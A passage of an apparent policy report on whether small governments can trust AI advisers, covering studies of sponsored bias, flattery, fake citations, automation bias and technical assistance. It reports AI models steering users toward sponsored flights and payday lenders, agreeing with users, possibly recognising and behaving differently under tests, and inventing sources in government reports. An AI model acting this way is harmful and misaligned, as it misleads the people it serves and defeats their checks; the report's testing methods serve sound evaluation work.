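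An official can look for the same signs in a policy paper. If a draft on a new customs database contains half a page of praise for one supplier but only two lines and a warning about the other, the official can ask for the same number of words and risks for each.

Instructing the system to act only in the customer's interest is less reliable. When Wu and colleagues gave some models this instruction, many recommended the expensive flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended it in more than 90 per cent of trials.

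Asking for a table worked much better in a later study, *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the flight experiments on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9 per cent to 1.0 per cent for the open-weight models and from 53 per cent to zero for the OpenAI models.

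A table probably helps because it puts the two prices next to each other, but it can only compare the options it lists. In a further experiment, a user in financial distress asked for help, and the hidden instructions promoted high-interest payday lenders. The two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 96 per cent. The user had no list of better options to compare. A table of port loans would similarly omit the option of repairing the existing port.

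### American and Chinese models

A small state could try to avoid one country's influence by consulting models from another. The flight experiments suggest that a provider's nationality is a poor guide to commercial bias. Wu and colleagues tested models from five American companies and two Chinese ones. Qwen-3 Next, from the Chinese company Alibaba, recommended the sponsored flight 70 per cent of the time, a rate between those of Grok and GPT-5.1. Maier and colleagues tested three other Qwen models, whose rates ranged from 29 to 81 per cent. A ministry that tests one of a company's models therefore learns little about its others.

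An AI company's nationality is more likely to matter in foreign policy. Tuvalu has diplomatic relations with Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, and Chinese regulations require AI providers to keep their systems' output in line with "core socialist values". American companies are subject to pressure from their own government. A ministry in Tuvalu could ask models from both countries to compare a loan from Taiwan with a loan from China on identical terms. The two loans would have different diplomatic consequences, so a preference for one would not prove bias. But if the models disagreed sharply, officials would know not to leave the question to either.

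### Agreement with the minister

An AI system's advice may also lean toward what the government using it already believes. People often like to hear that they are right, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because the update had made it too flattering and agreeable.

The company's rules now treat avoiding flattery as part of normal behaviour, and the August 2026 revision clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported assumptions in a question. For example, a minister who asks how large a new stadium should be is assuming that the country needs one. A good adviser would challenge that assumption before discussing its size.

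A model's recommendations can also depend on clues about the person asking. In the flight experiments, details such as occupation suggested whether a customer was rich or poor. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64 per cent of the richer customers and 49 per cent of the poorer ones. Considering a traveller's budget may be sensible, but a model that tailored its advice to what a minister wanted to hear would be nearly worthless as a check on that minister.

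Suppose a tourism official who supports the stadium and a treasury official who opposes it each consult the same AI system. If the system favours the view of whoever is asking, both could arrive at the cabinet meeting with what looks like independent support but is only a better-written version of what they already believed.

Memory could make this worse. The October 2026 Spec explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand a person's intentions and preferences, according to Newsroom America. This is helpful in a personal assistant, but a minister who has spent months using the same account to plan a stadium may get an answer that favours it, even to a neutral question. A ministry could reduce the risk by having an official who does not know what the minister wants ask the question from a new account with no stored memory.

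OpenAI treats objectivity as a default that a user can override with an explicit instruction. This is reasonable for a speech, but it also lets a minister get a one-sided paper by asking for one, without repeatedly rewording the question.

### Testing advice on a digital tax

A digital services tax is a tax on the revenue that technology companies earn from a country's users. Suppose foreign companies earn $40 million a year from users on an island of 300,000 people. A 3 per cent tax would raise $1.2 million if sales did not fall. If 10,000 of them each pay an AI provider $240 a year, the provider would owe only $72,000 of the tax.

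The provider would care more about other countries copying the tax. If governments where it earns $10 billion a year adopted it, the provider would owe $300 million. It therefore has an interest in the general argument about these taxes, even though the island hardly matters to it.

The ministry asks an AI system whether to introduce the tax, and the system recommends against it. This does not show that the system is biased, because an honest adviser with no stake might give the same advice. The companies might pass the tax on to local customers, and collecting it could be difficult. The United States has also threatened tariffs against countries that adopt such taxes. If the island sells $20 million of fish a year to American buyers, a 10 per cent tariff could cost it up to $2 million, more than the tax would raise.

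The ministry can learn more by changing one detail at a time, as with the suppliers' names on the database bids. It could tell two models, from competing providers A and B, that one company would pay the largest share of the tax, naming A in half the runs and B in the other half. The invented results below show the percentage of answers that support the tax.

| Company that would pay most | Provider A's model | Provider B's model |
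|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 62% |
| B | 55% | 60% |

When Provider A would pay the tax instead of Provider B, support from A's model falls by 15 points, while support from B's model rises by 2. This 17-point difference suggests that at least one model favours its own provider. If the models were responding to some fact about A, such as its size, their support would probably have moved in the same direction. B's model supports the tax more often overall, but that is weaker evidence because the models could differ for reasons unrelated to who pays.

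The ministry would need many runs to be confident of this. With 100 answers in each of the four cells, the margin of error on the 17 points would be about 19 points, so the result could easily be due to chance. With 400 in each cell, the margin would be about 10 points. Those 1,600 answers would cost $80 at five cents each. Paying someone to set up the test and read a sample of the answers would cost more than that.

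Other versions could test other sources of slant. The ministry could say in one version that the minister supports the tax and in another that the minister opposes it, to measure how far the model follows the user. It could also exempt AI subscriptions in one version and streaming video in another, and compare the effects on the model's advice. It should repeat each version in different words, as Wu and colleagues did, and include a model from a company that would not pay the tax.

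### What a null result would mean

If support for the tax is close to 60 per cent in all four cells, the ministry could be fairly confident that neither model has a large bias towards its own provider on this question. A test of this size could still miss a bias of 5 points, and the tested versions may not stay available for a repeat. Maier and colleagues could still access only two of the four OpenAI models in the original flight study.

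The test would also miss a bias that both models share. If both were trained on the same industry studies, they might exaggerate the tax's costs no matter which company would pay. Comparing more models would not solve this if they were all trained on similar text. An economist would have to check the arguments against evidence from countries that have such a tax.

Faulty measurement can also produce a null result. Maier and colleagues used a second AI model to judge whether each answer recommended the sponsored flight. In their first attempt, the judge used up its word limit on hidden reasoning and returned no verdict, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7 per cent instead of the roughly 65 per cent they had expected. Someone who saw only the 4.7 per cent figure might have concluded that the models were nearly unbiased.

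The ministry can guard against this by adding a hidden instruction to favour provider A and running the test again. If the results do not change, either the model ignored the instruction or the test cannot detect bias, and reading a few dozen answers should show which. If the test does detect this deliberate bias, a null result from the same test is much more credible.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists this among the limitations of the company's own safety assessment and says that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Hundreds of nearly identical questions about a digital tax could look like a test. The ministry could spread them out and mix them with ordinary work, but it could not be sure that this had solved the problem.

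The Risk Report deals with a more serious possibility called misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from this was low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

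This is not evidence that Claude has hidden aims, and catastrophic harm is very different from a slanted tax paper. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

The specialists in the review had the company's internal report and still could not confidently rule out unintended aims, so a ministry that sees only the model's answers cannot expect to do so. The ministry can still test whether the model's advice on a tax changes with the name of the company that would pay it.

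## Can a government with few economists catch bad advice?

Advice can pass every test for bias and still be wrong, and a ministry with four economists may have nobody free to notice. The best-documented failures involve fabricated sources in government reports. None of these reports came from a small state, and most had little to do with economic policy, but they are still useful evidence because it is usually clear who found the mistakes and often clear who missed them.

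### Fabricated sources in government reports

On 18 February 2025, the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø published a proposal to close schools and kindergartens and invited comments. PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025), which the municipality later commissioned, reports that staff had written a text about school size, asked ChatGPT to summarise it, and then asked for sources. Seven of the sources ChatGPT supplied did not exist. One was a book attributed to Thomas Nordahl, a real professor, who told a newspaper that he had never before been quoted on something he had not written, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1009*.

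The report went through at least two rounds of internal reading. In the first, members of the project group read the drafts, and someone left a comment asking whether AI had generated the sources. Nobody followed this up properly. The working group began checking the reference list but did not finish, partly because it had two fewer days than expected. In the second round, the report went to section heads, senior managers and the political secretariat. Several of them received it on a Friday, with a presentation due the following Monday.

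Staff at the University of Tromsø found the fake references more than five weeks after publication. They had checked the references while writing the teacher training programme's response to the proposal. The municipality then stopped the consultation.

PwC concluded that the fake sources had not affected the proposal's conclusion, because the council had already decided in 2021 that it wanted fewer and larger schools. That is plausible, but PwC also found it unclear what had determined the new school structure, so its conclusion is less informative about the choice of individual schools. In September 2024 the municipality adopted a policy requiring staff always to check AI text, but it offered no training, and the text may have been written before the policy. Staff mostly used private ChatGPT accounts. The Joint Research Centre (2026), the European Commission's research service, found similar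 informal use in its interviews with civil servants in the EU.

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which has roughly half a million people, had two cases in 2025. In August it published the Education Accord, a ten-year plan that cost C$755,000 and took two professors 18 months. In September the broadcaster Radio-Canada reported that at least 15 of the plan's sources did not exist. According to DigiconAsia (2025), some were examples that style guides label as fictitious, so someone doing a quick web search might have found the titles and thought the sources were real.

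It is unclear how many people had checked the references. The professors said they did not know where the errors arose and could "only assume that it happened with government". The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government* reports that the education department later hinted at the same explanation and hired an outside firm to check every reference.

The second case was Deloitte's 526-page health staffing plan, which cost the province nearly C$1.6 million. It passed through both the firm and the health department, which published it in May 2025. In November, *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*, an article by the local news site The Independent, identified at least four false citations, some of which the site had confirmed by writing to the supposed authors. Two of the four were cited for claims about costs. Deloitte,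 whose Australian firm had recently agreed to a partial refund over a similar report, said its corrections would not affect the findings, according to CTV News.

South Africa's draft national AI policy got furthest through government before its errors were reported. Civil servants drafted it, the minister's office reviewed it and the Cabinet approved it on 25 March 2026, according to The Next Web's *South Africa used AI to write its AI policy*. The government published it on 10 April. Two weeks later the organisation Article One wrote to the minister about problems in the draft, and the next day News24 reported that at least six of the draft's 67 references were fictitious. Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings* says the editors of three real journals confirmed that they had never published the articles cited. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the policy on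 26 April. In a statement reproduced in Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All*, he called unchecked AI citations the "most plausible explanation".

This kind of failure can happen even in large governments and in institutions with many economists. South Africa, where it occurred, has more than 60 million people. Retraction Watch's *World Bank report ‘removed for review’ of nonexistent references* describes a World Bank study of obesity in South Asia. Three of the study's four authors worked for the Bank, and 14 of its 148 references to academic articles were to papers that do not exist. CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* describes similar cases from the European Union's cybersecurity agency and the White House.

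In each case, someone outside the organisation that published the report found the error. A country of 12,000 people has few researchers or journalists who could do the same. If its government publishes the reports it receives, people in other countries can check them. The first reader to doubt the World Bank study was a researcher in Pakistan who came across it in a WhatsApp group. However, governments often keep advice on loans and trade negotiations confidential, so outsiders cannot check it.

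Independent checks of AI systems themselves are also rare. For *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (2026), Galdon Clavell and Magaard looked for published audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and much of Asia. They count fewer than 20 in ten years, and no fully published audit in the Caribbean. Both work for an auditing organisation, so they have a stake in the subject.

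### What a spot check would find

If six of the 67 references were fake, an official in South Africa who looked up ten at random would have had about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one fake. Checking 20 would have raised the chance to 89 per cent.

| Document | References | Known fakes | Chance that ten random checks find a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa's draft AI policy | 67 | 6 | 64% |
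| World Bank obesity study (academic articles only) | 148 | 14 | 64% |
| Education Accord | about 450 | 15 | 29% |

The figure of 450 for the Education Accord comes from the education minister at the time, quoted in The Independent's *PCs ‘not prioritizing’ review of AI policies following Education Accord scandal*. Fake references were rarer there, so an official would have needed to check about 29 to have the same chance of finding one as in South Africa.

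Even checking all 67 South African references, at five minutes each, would take one person less than six hours and require no knowledge of economics. A ministry could also make consultants supply a copy of every source and the page that supports each claim. Somebody has to read each document rather than just check that a link works, because one of Deloitte's false citations linked to a real article on another subject.

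### Errors with no missing source

Removing a fake citation does not show whether the claim it supported is true. Deloitte's plan cited a study by Martha MacLeod and other nursing researchers to support the claim that retention bonuses save money. MacLeod told The Independent that the team had never done a cost-effectiveness analysis and had never had the financial data for one. Bonuses might still save money, but that depends on how many nurses would leave without them, which checking references can't establish. If a health service pays 100 nurses $10,000 each to stay, and replacing a nurse costs $50,000, the bonuses save money only if more than 20 of those nurses would otherwise have left.

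A revenue forecast can be wrong even when every source is real. Suppose an island's government collects and spends $100 million a year. The island's economy grows by 4 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation, and the government plans to raise spending at the same rate. To forecast revenue, it needs an estimate of tax buoyancy, the percentage by which revenue grows when the economy grows by 1 per cent. An AI system takes a figure of 1.3 from a sound study of a larger country and forecasts that revenue will grow by 5.2 per cent a year. But the island's true figure is 0.7, so revenue will grow by only 2.8 per cent a year.

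| Year | Planned spending | Revenue if buoyancy is 1.3 | Revenue if buoyancy is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $100.0 million | $100.0 million | $100.0 million |
| 1 | $104.0 million | $105.2 million | $102.8 million |
| 3 | $112.5 million | $116.4 million | $108.6 million |
| 5 | $121.7 million | $128.8 million | $114.8 million |

The AI system forecasts a surplus of about $7 million in the fifth year and total savings of about $20 million by then. The government would actually run a deficit of about $7 million that year and would have borrowed about $20 million, plus interest.

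The figure of 1.3 may be correct for the country it came from, where rising incomes push people into higher tax brackets. On the island, most of the growth might come from new hotels that pay no tax for their first ten years. An official who looked up the study would find that the AI system had quoted it accurately.

An official with ten years of accounts could still catch the error in an afternoon. If the economy grew by 40 per cent over that period and revenue by 28 per cent, buoyancy was about 0.7. But the official has to know that the forecast depends on buoyancy, which a long report might mention only in an appendix. Waiting for the error to show up in revenue is risky, because the shortfall after the first year would be only $2.4 million, which people could easily blame on a poor tourist season. If nobody questions the 1.3, the adviser has real authority over the budget.

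Mistakes about local law can be just as hard to notice. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 1,042 questions, some about tax. The best model answered 90.5 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly. On written answers, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness, and only about half the legal provisions the models cited were right. Answers that seemed more relevant to the question were, if anything, less likely to be correct.

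Web access, which the models did not have, would probably have helped. But Colombia has about 50 million people and a large legal literature, whereas a small state's laws may not be online at all. *CIVI* (2026) points out that a model's accuracy on one country's public information does not show how reliable it is on another's, so even good results for Colombia would not show that the models are reliable for a small state.

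### Whether officials notice a wrong answer

Officials who know enough to spot bad advice may still accept it without enough checking because a machine produced it. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 125 caseworkers who help people apply for food benefits at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. Most also saw suggestions from a chatbot, and the researchers controlled how many were wrong.

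On the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, caseworkers without a chatbot were right 38 per cent of the time. A correct suggestion raised this to 73 per cent, and a wrong one lowered it to about 20 per cent. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, by about two-thirds, so many caseworkers must have given up answers they would have got right alone. The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04).

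These results also support using AI. At those rates, a chatbot would have to be wrong about two-thirds of the time before caseworkers did worse with it than without it. Caseworkers also often ignored good advice. Those with a perfect chatbot were right only 65 per cent of the time on hard questions. But an average over many small questions is a poor guide for a finance ministry, where one wrong answer about a large loan could outweigh dozens of right ones about routine matters.

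An experiment at the Central Bank of Ireland comes closer to a finance ministry's work. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context*, Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) gave 143 staff a task on either an insurer's report or a large set of insurance data. On the report task, AI raised the quality of answers by 17 per cent and cut the time by about a third. On the data task, staff with AI scored 32.3 out of 40, and those without it scored 36.5. The tools used GPT-4o, which is far weaker than current models, so the size of the loss is out of date. The experiment still shows that trained staff can do worse with an AI system than with a spreadsheet, at least when the system is poor at the task.

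Better models may not make people more careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A ministry that has found nothing wrong in 50 AI-written papers may barely read the next one.

Other experiments found little or no automation bias. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three from the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. When a prediction conflicted with other evidence, participants were no more likely to follow it if it came from an algorithm than if it came from a human expert. This is reassuring about AI in particular, but officials could still defer too much to both algorithms and experts. The civil servants may also have been unusually wary, because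 they took part soon after a scandal over an algorithm that Dutch tax authorities had used to assess childcare benefits.

Training may help officials catch bad advice. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets showed less automation bias than the public. Their courses cover AI and high-stakes decisions, although the researchers could not prove that this caused the difference.

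Expertise and a personal stake in the task also seem to matter. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that fitted their work, while five of the nine paid online workers to judge matters they had no knowledge of or stake in. Finance officials should therefore be less prone to automation bias, since they have a stake in their country's budget. But in a ministry of four people, the person checking a trade agreement may be a tax specialist, who is in much the same position as a caseworker covering a dozen benefit programmes.

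Time pressure makes checking less likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Telling officials to be careful will therefore achieve little if they receive a report on Friday and have to present it on Monday. The ministry would do better to schedule time for checking the report before commissioning it.

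Disclosing an adviser's interests may not make people resist bad advice. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was plainly better. A chatbot promoting the worse fund reduced correct choices by almost 30 percentage points, and it was just as persuasive when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in the sale. The participants were members of the public, and an economist should do better. But a disclosure rule probably cannot replace someone who compares the options.

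### Checking one model with another

A ministry that cannot spare an economist could ask a second AI system to check the first. This costs very little, and with web access the second system could look up every reference and redo every calculation. Such a check would probably have caught most of the fake references in Tromsø and South Africa. It is less useful when both systems have learned the same mistake.

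Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much this matters. Suppose the first model accepts a share p₁ of false claims and the second accepts a share p₂. The correlation between their errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated. The share of false claims that both accept is then:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The researchers tested 15 open-weight models on simple true-or-false statements. When they read the models' verdicts from internal signals instead of written answers, one method gave an average correlation of 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. The table applies these figures to a first model that accepts 20 per cent of false claims.

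| Second model | False claims it accepts | Correlation | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20% (first model only) |
| Unrelated errors | 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| Different family | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

A second opinion more than halves the number of missed errors here and is well worth the few cents it costs. But it still misses about twice as many as it would if the models' errors were unrelated. Choosing a more accurate checker helps more than choosing one from a different model family. In the researchers' data, using different families reduced shared errors from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent with one method but increased them from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent with another.

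Adding more models does not solve the problem. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which nine leading models, acting as a panel of judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models, so this limit may not disappear as models improve.

An official can also look for contradictions without knowing the right answer. The official could ask a model whether the island's revenue will grow faster than its economy and then, in a separate conversation, whether it will not. If it answers yes to both, one answer must be wrong. But Gorbett and colleagues point out that a model can be consistently wrong. In their example, two models both accept the false statement in ten of 100 pairs of opposites. In six of those ten pairs, they also accept the true statement, which exposes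 the error. In the other four, they accept only the false statement, which looks the same as agreement on the truth.

A second model asked to review the island's forecast could easily give consistent but wrong answers, because its training data may include the same studies of larger countries, which would make 1.3 look normal. It is more likely to flag the figure if the ministry gives it ten years of the island's accounts and asks it to list every assumption, say which country each came from, and compare each with the island's own record. The accounts may still not explain why revenue lags behind the economy, so someone may have to ask the tax office about the hotels.

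## Does relying on an adviser build local skill or replace it?

An official who thinks to ask the tax office about the hotels must already have been taught that revenue can grow more slowly than the economy. Donors who send advisers often promise that local staff will learn such things from the advisers and later do the work themselves.

Suppose an adviser spends a year helping a finance ministry manage its debt. When the adviser leaves, the ministry may have only a finished debt plan. Its staff may also have learned to write the next plan. Or they may have learned only to judge it, for example by noticing that it assumes the economy will grow twice as fast as it ever has.

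For a very small ministry, learning to judge policy plans may matter more than learning to write them. If Haque and his co-authors are right that some skills will have to keep coming from abroad, Tuvalu needs someone who can tell when a visiting specialist is wrong, but not its own specialist in every tax. A government that receives finished plans year after year without learning to judge or write them depends on its adviser, however good the plans are.

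### Why advisers concentrate on finishing the work

An adviser might write a revenue forecast alone in 10 days, or in 25 days with a local official who does most of the calculations and makes mistakes. Either way, the donor can count the forecast and the minister can put it in the budget, but working alone leaves the adviser 15 days for other tasks. The benefit of the slower method appears a year later, when the adviser may be in another country.

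Some IMF staff described a similar problem to de Las Casas and Balasubramanian (2022), in *The Capacity Development Work of the IMF in Small Developing States*, a background paper for the IMF's evaluators. The staff suspected that some experts cared more about impressing their managers at headquarters than about finding practical solutions for small countries. These experts tended to recommend the best system in theory when a simpler one would have been easier to run. Outside donors, who pay for more than 80 per cent of this work in the field, also expect results.

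Ministries, like their advisers, often put finishing the work ahead of teaching staff to do it. A minister who must present a budget in six weeks will not want the forecast to take longer so that staff can learn from it. A consultancy has even less reason to teach, because a client that can manage alone may not hire it again.

AI providers collect subscription fees whether or not users learn anything. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, contrast AI systems with a good mentor, who would notice a student returning with the same kind of problem and stop supplying the answer. Current AI systems almost never withhold answers for that reason.

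### Evaluations of technical assistance

The best-known early study of technical assistance is UNDP's *Rethinking technical cooperation* (1993), edited by the economist Elliot Berg. It dealt with Africa, where most countries are far larger than a small state. Berg concluded that foreign experts often completed their tasks but did much less to help governments manage without them. He was especially critical of pairing resident experts with local counterparts, the arrangement Botswana thought it could not afford. UNDP later said the book helped start a wider debate about whether aid worked.

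*Institution building as a development assistance method*, a literature review for the Swedish aid agency Sida, also found aid agencies less effective at building institutions than at other work. It puts less of the blame on advisers, because building institutions is inherently difficult and more political than donors tend to recognise. For example, an expert who can write a tax manual alone still cannot make a ministry promote the people who know how to use it.

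The fullest evidence on small states comes from de Las Casas and Balasubramanian, who interviewed and surveyed officials and IMF staff, reviewed documents, and used the IMF's internal data for 2010–2020. The IMF spent an average of about $700,000 a year on technical assistance and training in each small developing state. Officials thought highly of this help, and about 90 per cent of the IMF staff surveyed said it was effective at building capacity. But governments often failed to carry out the advice, and World Bank measures of how well their institutions worked improved only slightly over the decade.

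The staff were rating their own organisation, so their answers deserve less weight than the slow improvement. The World Bank measures are also inconclusive, because they cover much more than the offices the IMF helped, and institutions might have become worse without that help. The IMF's own project ratings average 2.39 for small developing states, 2.48 for low-income developing countries and 2.65 for advanced economies. The differences are small, and a project could earn a good rating because the adviser did the work.

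De Las Casas and Balasubramanian describe how advisers who start by teaching a ministry's staff can end up helping with its daily operations, because a ministry with too few staff does not carry out the advice and then needs more help. Some IMF staff feared they were trying to fill "a bottomless hole". They also reported governments that accepted free help with no real intention of using it, or that requested a study as an excuse to delay a difficult reform.

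Governments were more likely to carry out advice when the IMF kept resident advisers or short-term experts on the ground, according to an internal study that the paper cites. This may be because those advisers can help when something goes wrong, or because the IMF sends more people to governments that are already keen to follow its advice.

### Foreign staff in the Solomon Islands finance ministry

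Solomon Islands, which then had about 450,000 people, took in foreign staff on a much larger scale. After five years of violence, its government asked for help, and in 2003 Australia and other countries in the region sent the Regional Assistance Mission to Solomon Islands (RAMSI). According to ECDPM's *Provision of Technical Assistance Personnel in the Solomon Islands*, RAMSI aimed to stabilise the country and strengthen the state by reforming its core institutions. In the finance ministry, some foreigners were advisers and others held ordinary posts, as foreigners had in Botswana.

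The advisers got a lot done. Devpolicy's *RAMSI Solomons saved from sinking but drifting and taking in water* (2013) credits the mission with restoring the ministry's badly damaged systems and controls. RNZ's *Report points to achievements of Solomon Islands regional assistance mission* says revenues rose, the government was clearing its debts, and departments were completing annual reports for the first time in many years.

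It is less clear how much local staff learned. The mission created an Economic Reform Unit in the ministry. Devpolicy's *RAMSI so near and yet so far* (2013) gives the unit as an example of successful technical help from inside government, while the other Devpolicy article calls it the mission's main instrument for influencing economic policy. Both could be right, because a unit that teaches local economists to analyse policy may also teach them to prefer the donor's policies.

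Early in the Solomon Islands mission, its deputy head, Paul Ash, told RNZ that the gains were "fairly fragile" and that capacity building was the key to making them last. Australia was still paying for advisers years later. A review for DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, asked the heads of Solomon Islands ministries whether the adviser posts planned from 2011–12 were good value and whether capacity could be developed more cheaply. DFAT later commissioned another review because it was concerned that its programme might improve the central agencies without improving the ministries that provide services.

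The Lowy Institute's *Australia's costly investment in Solomon Islands* says the mission helped rebuild the machinery of government but cost Australia some 2.6 billion Australian dollars and left Solomon Islands among the most aid-dependent countries in the world. The money paid for the whole mission, including police, not just for repairing one ministry. Aid dependence is different from lack of skill, but a government that relies on donors for much of its money will find it hard to tell them it no longer wants their advisers.

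### Training in a ministry of ten people

People who learn from an adviser may not stay. De Las Casas and Balasubramanian call a small agency's reliance on one person for a skill "one-person risk", and say emigration makes it worse.

Suppose each trained official has a 20 per cent chance of leaving in any year, whether to emigrate, retire or take a better job. If the ministry trains one person to analyse debt, the chance that this person is still there after three years is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent. Training more people improves the odds that at least one remains:

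| Officials trained | At least one remains after three years | At least one remains after five years |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | 33% |
| Two | 76% | 55% |
| Three | 88% | 70% |
| Ten | 99.9% | 98% |

A ministry of 200 could train ten people in debt analysis fairly easily, but a ministry of ten would have to train its whole staff, who also have to cover taxes, trade and the budget. The real odds may be worse than the table suggests, because it assumes that people leave independently, and a change of government or a recruitment drive abroad could lead several to leave at once. Training may also encourage people to leave by making them more employable.

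Some officials asked that the IMF's plans include ways to keep skilled staff. The evaluation suggests training as many of the relevant officials as possible and holding more of the training regionally. An official who leaves for a regional body may still be willing to answer a former colleague's questions.

Teaching people to judge advice may suit these ministries better than teaching one person to produce it. A one-day session could show all ten officials how to find the growth assumption in a debt plan and compare it with actual growth over the past ten years. The ministry would still have that skill after most departures, whereas it could lose the benefit of a year spent teaching one person to build a debt model when that person resigns.

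### Whether consultants make their clients more efficient

In *The Big Con* (2023), the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue that heavy use of consultancies weakens governments. People learn to run a tax system or a health service partly by doing it, so a government that hands the work to consultants loses the chance to learn. It then needs consultants again and becomes less able to tell whether they are any good.

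Consultants reply that they more than pay for themselves. Their British trade body says that clients can expect £6 back for every £1 they spend on fees, according to *Using management consultancy brings inefficiency to the NHS* (Policy & Politics, 2018). A firm could add that some skills are not worth keeping in-house. For example, a country that restructures its debt once a decade would have to employ a specialist it needed in only one year out of ten.

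Ian Kirkpatrick, Andrew Sturdy and colleagues tested how management consultants affected efficiency, using data from 120 hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals in England, for the four years to 2012–13. The University of Bristol's *Management consultancy and inefficiency in the NHS* reports that trusts spending more on consultants tended to have higher costs, and that consultants had no significant effect on patients' ratings of their experience.

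*Higher consulting spending makes NHS trusts less efficient, study suggests*, a trade press article, reports a small extra cost of about £900 for every £100,000 spent on consulting. The average trust spent £1.2 million a year on consultants and lost a further £10,600, by this estimate. If the industry's figure were right, those fees should have brought in £7.2 million. The missing benefit is more damaging to the consultants' case than the extra loss, because the fees were more than 100 times larger than that loss.

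Hospitals in trouble may be more likely to hire consultants, so the trouble could explain both the high costs and the fees. Warwick Business School, where Kirkpatrick worked, lists two possible reasons for the results: consultants may not have understood the health service, and managers may have failed to supervise them or follow up on their advice. A minority of trusts did become more efficient.

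The same data support part of Mazzucato and Collington's argument. PolicyBristol's *A consultancy habit?* reports that past spending on consultants strongly predicted further spending, even when the consultants had failed to improve performance. This looks like dependency, though a trust with a long building project might also hire consultants every year because the project is unfinished.

The University of Bristol's *Improving management consultancy use in the NHS* reports that trusts with more managers used consultants the most, so consultants do not seem to have been filling in for missing staff. Managers may create work for consultants, since somebody has to commission a study and read it. If so, hiring more officials would not by itself reduce a government's use of outside advice. It might still help the government use that advice better, but the study did not measure this.

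Hospital trusts are large organisations that buy many kinds of consulting, while a small finance ministry may buy two or three studies a year. Such a ministry is less likely to develop a habit of overspending on consultants, but one bad study could affect it much more.

### What people learn when they work with AI

AI helped undergraduates learn in an experiment at an American college. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half were allowed to use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, those students averaged 7.2 percentage points more than the others, who averaged 56 per cent. A week later they were still ahead by 3.9 points, although that difference could more easily be due to chance. The later lead equals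 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary, which is similar to the average effect of 0.19 in 14 earlier experiments.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found that software developers learned less when they used AI. They asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for those who had not, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The AI users did not complete the tasks significantly faster. The study came from Anthropic, which sells AI systems for programmers and had no commercial reason to want this result.

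The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. This matters for a ministry that hopes its staff will judge AI work without learning to do the work themselves. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. If so, staff may need some practice doing the work to learn how to judge it.

Liu and colleagues found a smaller loss with a simpler task. In their second experiment, 585 Americans recruited online solved fraction problems, and about half of the participants had an AI assistant. The researchers took the assistant away after about ten minutes. The people who had used it then solved 71 per cent of the remaining problems, compared with 77 per cent for those who had never had it.

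How people used AI seems to explain much of the disagreement between these studies:

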